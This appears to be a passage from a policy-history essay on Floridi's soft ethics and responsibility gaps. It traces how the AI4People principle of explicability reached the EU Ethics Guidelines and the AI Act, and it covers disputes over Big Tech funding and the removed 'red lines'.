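- The public accountability gap is the same failure in government. Discretion moves from officials who meet citizens to programmers and private contractors, whose work is harder to scrutinise.
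- The active responsibility gap concerns prevention. Engineers, managers or users may not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

They warned lawmakers against "legal solutionism", the belief that new legal rules alone can close these gaps. A no-fault compensation scheme would pay the victim of a crash without establishing who should have prevented it. A rich company might treat fines as a cost of doing business, and liability law seldom applies to careless conduct that causes no provable harm.

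Santoni de Sio and Mecacci instead proposed "meaningful human control", a theory that Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, a member of the journal's board. It has two conditions. Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person involved both understands the system well enough and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. After an Uber car in automated mode hit a pedestrian, the legal process concentrated on the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought this view of who was in control was too narrow, and their tracking condition would also take companies and regulators into account.

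This account of responsibility is more detailed than Floridi's, but it is only an outline. A carmaker's reasons and a pedestrian's can conflict, and the tracking condition doesn't by itself settle whose should prevail. Philosophers have not agreed about responsibility gaps either. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a 2024 survey of the debate, Da Silva was still assessing under what conditions they exist and whether they are morally bad.

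### Heilinger's critique and the defence of soft ethics

Jan-Christoph Heilinger's research article *The Ethics of AI Ethics. A Constructive Critique* (2022) questioned the whole practice of AI ethics, identifying conceptual, substantive and procedural problems. He wanted ethicists to resist hype, treat AI as infrastructure that is present everywhere, and address structural injustice, meaning unfairness built into the background of society. He also wanted them to open their discussions to more people and draw more on philosophical ethics.

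All three demands are difficult to meet through soft ethics. If AI is infrastructure, like roads or electricity, rules for the whole network matter more than the extra steps one company chooses to take. Structural injustice is also hard to correct through such choices. The delivery company can pay its couriers for waiting time without changing why they have no better job to go to. And since soft ethics begins where legal obligation ends, the company decides whom to consult.

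A defender can use the 2018 letter to answer the first two objections. Soft ethics covers the same moral questions as hard ethics, so nothing excludes justice from it. Where injustice requires a change in the law, hard ethics is the right approach. This answer works as long as people do both. But Floridi ended by urging Europe to make soft ethics a priority, which is strange if the worst problems need hard ethics.

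The procedural objection is harder to answer. Floridi listed engaging with the people affected as one of the four tasks of digital ethics, but he gave them no power to insist on it, and could not have done so without turning soft ethics into law. Soft ethics also relies on the awareness and motivation of engineers and managers, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear may be lacking (their fourth gap).

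Critics outside the journal have been harsher. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, published in the sister journal *AI and Ethics*, called AI principles meaningless, isolated and "toothless". O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, pointed out that there is no legal demand to be ethical. Floridi could accept that, since he meant soft ethics to cover what the law leaves open. He expected pressure to come from a "normative cascade", in which ethics shapes public opinion, opinion shapes law, and law constrains companies. He conceded that the cascade becomes obvious mainly when the public turns against something, which may be after people have been harmed.

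Another objection concerns who benefits. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen described a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy ethics and university labs supply it. Technology companies paid for some of Floridi's Oxford work, so it is open to that suspicion. This is a reason to want evidence that companies practising soft ethics behave differently, though it doesn't refute his argument. Neither 2018 piece was an attempt to collect such evidence.

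The defenders also make a positive case. Ugo Pagallo, who wrote the AI4People framework with Floridi and others, stresses what is lost when fear or ignorance keeps people from using technology. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he endorses soft ethics in response and connects it with soft law, meaning guidance that is not legally binding. This is a reasonable argument for guidance more flexible than statute, but it does little for the people Heilinger wants to bring into the discussion.

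Floridi's emphasis later moved towards law. In 2023 he wrote in the journal that enforceable demands for compliance were replacing "gentle invitations to do the right thing", and named the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI as the most influential examples. Soft ethics can still apply after that change, because every new law leaves some good conduct that it does not require. But the change also suggests that governments found voluntary good conduct insufficient.

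### Regulatory research that went to other journals

Floridi's group published much of its detailed work on regulation elsewhere. The clearest example is its work on auditing. In the 2021 letter, Floridi called conformity assessment, which means checking AI systems against the law's requirements, a crucial element of the proposed AI Act, but gave it only a few lines. Jakob Mökander, Floridi and two colleagues covered it fully in a 28-page guide to auditing under the proposal, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2022. Another sister journal, *AI & Society*, published the group's analysis of Chinese AI policy in 2021.

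Floridi also introduced soft ethics and digital sovereignty in letters in his own journal. A further paper on soft ethics appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, and one on digital sovereignty appeared in *Internet Policy Review*. The journal's ban on original research by its editor may explain this. The journal gave Floridi a place to name an idea or react quickly to a proposal, while the longer studies that an official might consult for detail often appeared elsewhere.

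The 2021 REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, offers a small check on this because universities had to list the research behind the practical impact they claimed. The first five items in the case built on Floridi's work were two books, a short piece in *Science*, the AI4People framework in *Minds and Machines*, and the soft ethics paper from *Philosophical Transactions*. None came from *Philosophy & Technology*, even though soft ethics first appeared there.

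## Traces of the journal and its editor in AI policy

Floridi's clearest influence on European AI policy is the principle of explicability, which holds that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and find out who is responsible for it. The principle reached the High-Level Expert Group through AI4People, the project he chaired. The project's framework appeared in a sister journal, and *Philosophy & Technology* played a much smaller part.

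### Forty-seven principles reduced to five

AI4People started in February 2018 with a committee of twelve experts under Floridi. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing documents rather than writing another list of principles from scratch. These included the Asilomar principles from a 2017 conference, a report by a House of Lords committee, and a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Together, the six documents contained 47 principles.

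Most of the 47 principles fitted under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. But Floridi and his co-authors found that all six documents also called for people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, which these headings did not cover. The Asilomar text called this "transparency", the Lords committee "intelligibility", and the European ethics group "accountability". AI4People combined these ideas as "explicability", which includes both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

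They argued that the other four principles depend on the fifth, explicability. For example, nobody can tell whether a bank's lending software is just without some idea of why it turns people down. This is a good reason to want explicability as a means to the other four, but a weaker reason to list it beside them as a principle of the same kind.

Calls for transparency were therefore already common by 2018, and AI4People added the word "explicability" and put it in a list of five principles. A later document that uses the word was probably influenced at least partly by the project, but one that only calls for transparency could have taken the idea from almost anywhere.

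### From the draft Guidelines to the AI Act

The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People paper went online. The group adopted all five of the paper's principles, cited the paper, and wrote that the project had "proposed and justified" them. It also credited the project with the idea that "environmentally friendly" technology should meet a higher standard than merely sustainable technology.

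Publication in a journal probably made little difference. Floridi and colleagues submitted the paper on 28 October 2018, and *Minds and Machines* accepted it five days later, which left reviewers little time to change anything. At least four of the thirteen authors (Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi) also sat on the expert group, which met five times between June and the release of the draft. Any of them could have explained the framework to the other members in person.

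The expert group had other sources too. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated its work for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the first theoretical input was the European ethics group's statement, which a representative presented at the first meeting. That statement was also one of the six documents AI4People had compared, so some of its ideas reached the expert group both directly and through AI4People.

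The final Ethics Guidelines were published on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. They have four principles, because the group dropped beneficence. Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial points and adds that opinions on such points often did not depend on whether people came from business, academia or civil society. The guidelines kept the term "explicability" and moved the mention of AI4People to a footnote.

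The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) then derives seven more concrete requirements from the four principles. The two halves of explicability become separate requirements, transparency, which includes explaining decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, and accountability. The AI Act repeats the seven in recital 27, part of the introductory text that explains the law's purpose. The table matches each AI4People principle with its nearest later equivalent, though the matches in the last column are only approximate.

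| AI4People, November 2018 | Draft Guidelines, December 2018 | Final Guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, recital 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence | No separate principle | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
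| Justice | Justice | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability | Explicability | Transparency; accountability |

Recital 27 calls the seven "non-binding ethical principles", and a recital creates no duties of its own. Recital 27 doesn't use the word "explicability", and refers instead to "traceability and explainability" under transparency. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the Commission used only five of the seven in its 2021 proposal and dismissed environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

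The Act's binding rules on explanation are in its articles. For example, the Act treats the use of software to score loan applicants as high-risk. Article 13 requires the software's maker to design and document it so that a bank using it can interpret the scores. Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 50 requires, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but it doesn't entitle them to an explanation of any decision.

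Article 86 comes closest to what AI4People wanted. The fourth of the project's 20 recommendations was that individuals be able to obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached its decision. Lawmakers had another reason to write such an article. In 2017 Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had argued in *International Data Privacy Law* that European data protection law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Anyone who accepted that argument but thought people should have this right would have wanted something like Article 86, even without a principle of explicability.

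AI4People also recommended monitoring AI products after their release and creating special zones in which to test them, and the Act provides for both. But regulators already monitored medicines after release, and financial regulators already ran supervised trials known as sandboxes. The Act does not include the "AI ombudsperson" or the compulsory liability insurance for some products that the project recommended.

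The Act became law in August 2024, but in late 2026 not all of it applies yet. Its bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models that August, and the duty to disclose chatbots in August 2026. The original timetable also set August 2026 for the obligations on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 13, the rule closest to AI4People's idea of intelligibility, is one of these obligations, so it has been among the parts of the Act most at risk of delay.

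### Policy citations of the journal

A policy citation is a reference to a scholarly work in a document by a government, parliament or international body. It at least names the publication, so it is better evidence than shared wording, which cannot show which journal, if any, an official had read.

The final Ethics Guidelines cite *Philosophy & Technology* once. A footnote to the statement that ethical conduct goes beyond compliance with existing law refers to the editor letter in which Floridi introduced soft ethics. The reference is apt, but Floridi belonged to the group that cited him and could have made the same point to its other members directly.

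The journal also had an indirect link to the Guidelines through the AI4People paper, which cites two of the journal's pieces. The soft ethics letter is cited for the claim that obeying the law is necessary but not enough. An article by Mariarosaria Taddeo on deterrence in cyberspace is cited for a warning that malicious uses of AI could intensify everything from email scams to cyber-warfare. Neither citation supports explicability, the principle that spread most widely.

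No citation of Floridi's 2020 letter on digital sovereignty has come to light in documents of the European Parliament, the Commission or the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, though it seems a more natural source for officials, given how much European institutions have written on the subject. Similar wording in those documents would be weak evidence of influence, because European politicians were already using the phrase "digital sovereignty" before he wrote about it. Policy work did influence the letter in one respect, since Floridi had served on the ethics advisory board for Britain's contact-tracing app, the letter's opening example.

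There appears to be no published count of the journal's policy citations. Someone could produce one from Overton, a database that links policy documents to the research they cite. A useful count would separate editor letters from research articles, exclude documents by bodies on which Floridi sat, and adjust for the different sizes of the sister journals. Without such a count, the small number of known citations is only weak evidence that the journal has had little influence, because an ordinary search can easily miss references in the footnotes of long official reports.

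### Oxford's case for Floridi's influence

The fullest claim for Floridi's effect on policy comes from his former university, Oxford, in *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, which says he had "influenced the influencers". It credits his research with changing AI ethics policies at Microsoft and Ernst & Young, and credits him with contributing to guidelines on data and AI in work with the Commission, both Houses of the British Parliament and the Vatican, among others. Oxford submitted the document to the 2021 REF, in which panels grade the practical impact of research and the grades affect public funding, so the university had a strong incentive to choose the most favourable evidence.

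Much of the support consists of four letters from people in the organisations concerned or close to them:

- Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, wrote of a "major impact" on government, business and universities.
- The chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, praised Floridi's work on the ethics of pandemic technology. Floridi sat on the centre's board.
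- The president of the Pontifical Academy for Life credited him with an "influential contribution" to the Rome Call, a statement on AI ethics that Microsoft and IBM signed in February 2020.
- A director at Microsoft wrote that his work had "tremendously contributed to our own thinking". Floridi had written the foreword to the company's 2018 document on the future of AI.

Letters like these have some value, because people inside an organisation know whose advice they took, and official documents rarely record it. But Oxford was collecting support for a claim, and it was unlikely to ask anyone who had ignored Floridi's advice. In the passages the university quoted, no writer names a particular rule that changed because of him.

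For the Ethics Guidelines, Oxford relied on the document itself and pointed assessors to the two pages with references to Floridi. One reference is to the soft ethics letter in *Philosophy & Technology*, but Oxford left the letter off its list of the research behind his impact. The last of the six items on that list, a 2016 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on how design can encourage ethical choices, also came from another journal.

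An innocent explanation for the omission is that assessors also considered the quality of the research, and an editor letter would have been a poor choice when Floridi had published a paper on the same idea elsewhere. Oxford could make its case without the journal, but the omission doesn't prove that the journal had no influence.

### The dispute over technology companies' money

Governments valued Floridi partly as an independent adviser, and journalists began to question his independence in 2019. Using freedom of information requests, Williams (2019) established in the New Statesman article *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google over five years. Much of the corporate funding at Oxford paid for technical research, but Google and its sister company DeepMind had also supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute.

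Some of that work was closely related to regulation. After their 2017 article on the right to an explanation, Floridi, Wachter and Mittelstadt received a Google grant for work on auditing automated decisions. Williams also found two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability that did not acknowledge DeepMind's support for their research. He did not accuse Floridi of failing to disclose anything.

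The institute replied that the Google grant had paid for a workshop at the company, that business provided only a small share of its funding, and that outside money did not compromise its research. It added that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently published papers that disclosed DeepMind's funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. However, it refused to reveal the value of each Google grant, so outsiders could not judge how much these projects depended on the company.

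EUobserver reported that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab. For a paper on AI principles published while he was on the expert group, he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Floridi told the outlet that he did all his research and advisory work with "full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

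That answers the suspicion that a company told Floridi what to write, but funding may also have influenced his work or career without any instruction. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They did not claim to prove that technology companies intended to influence academics, but argued that funding creates incentives that distort research whatever the intention. Mohamed Abdalla told EUobserver that scholars critical of the companies are less likely to apply for their money, so friendlier views become overrepresented among academics and policymakers. Floridi could be sincere and still have benefited from this effect. Nobody can test it on one person's career, since there is no record of what he would have written or whom he would have advised without the funding.

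Company funding is unlikely to be the reason for the explicability principle, because the House of Lords committee and the Commission's own ethics advisers had asked for much the same thing. Companies could also accept the principle fairly easily, since it sets conditions on AI systems without prohibiting any particular use. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and Facebook helped to found, included a version of it in its tenets.

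Prohibitions were much more contentious in the expert group. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, spent six months with a machine learning expert drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. They included lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document. The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, then told him to remove it. The final Guidelines list "critical concerns" instead of red lines.

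Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, blamed the head of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include most of the large technology companies. DigitalEurope's head declined to comment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. One of AI4People's thirteen authors also worked for DigitalEurope, and another worked for IBM.

Critics saw the group's membership as the underlying problem. EUobserver counted 26 business representatives and only six from civil society organisations, though its total of 56 members is higher than the official 52. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, later alleged in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that large technology companies had used the expert group to influence the early drafting of the AI Act. In what appears to be an official reply carried by IEU Monitoring, the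 Commission said that the task needed a broad range of expertise and that it had scrutinised the interests of experts appointed in a personal capacity. But it refused to give EUobserver these experts' declarations of interests, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check that scrutiny.

Neither EUobserver nor Williams blames Floridi for the removal of the red lines. But AlgorithmWatch says he and Dignum opposed another passage that the group cut, on the long-term risk that AI systems might escape human control. Smuha recalls that members argued about this subject until the last hour of their last meeting. Floridi was still complaining in 2026 that talk of superintelligence distracted from duller risks, so a settled conviction could easily explain his opposition.

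Every member, including Metzinger, signed the Guidelines, and none used the right to add a dissenting opinion. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the text "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on its subject. Floridi was more positive in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, where he described the text as a clear benchmark for responsible development.

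One of Metzinger's red lines, a ban on social scoring, later became law anyway in the AI Act. Even the expert group's 2018 draft had stated that governments should never systematically score their citizens. The Act does not restrict lethal autonomous weapons, because it exempts AI systems used only for military purposes.
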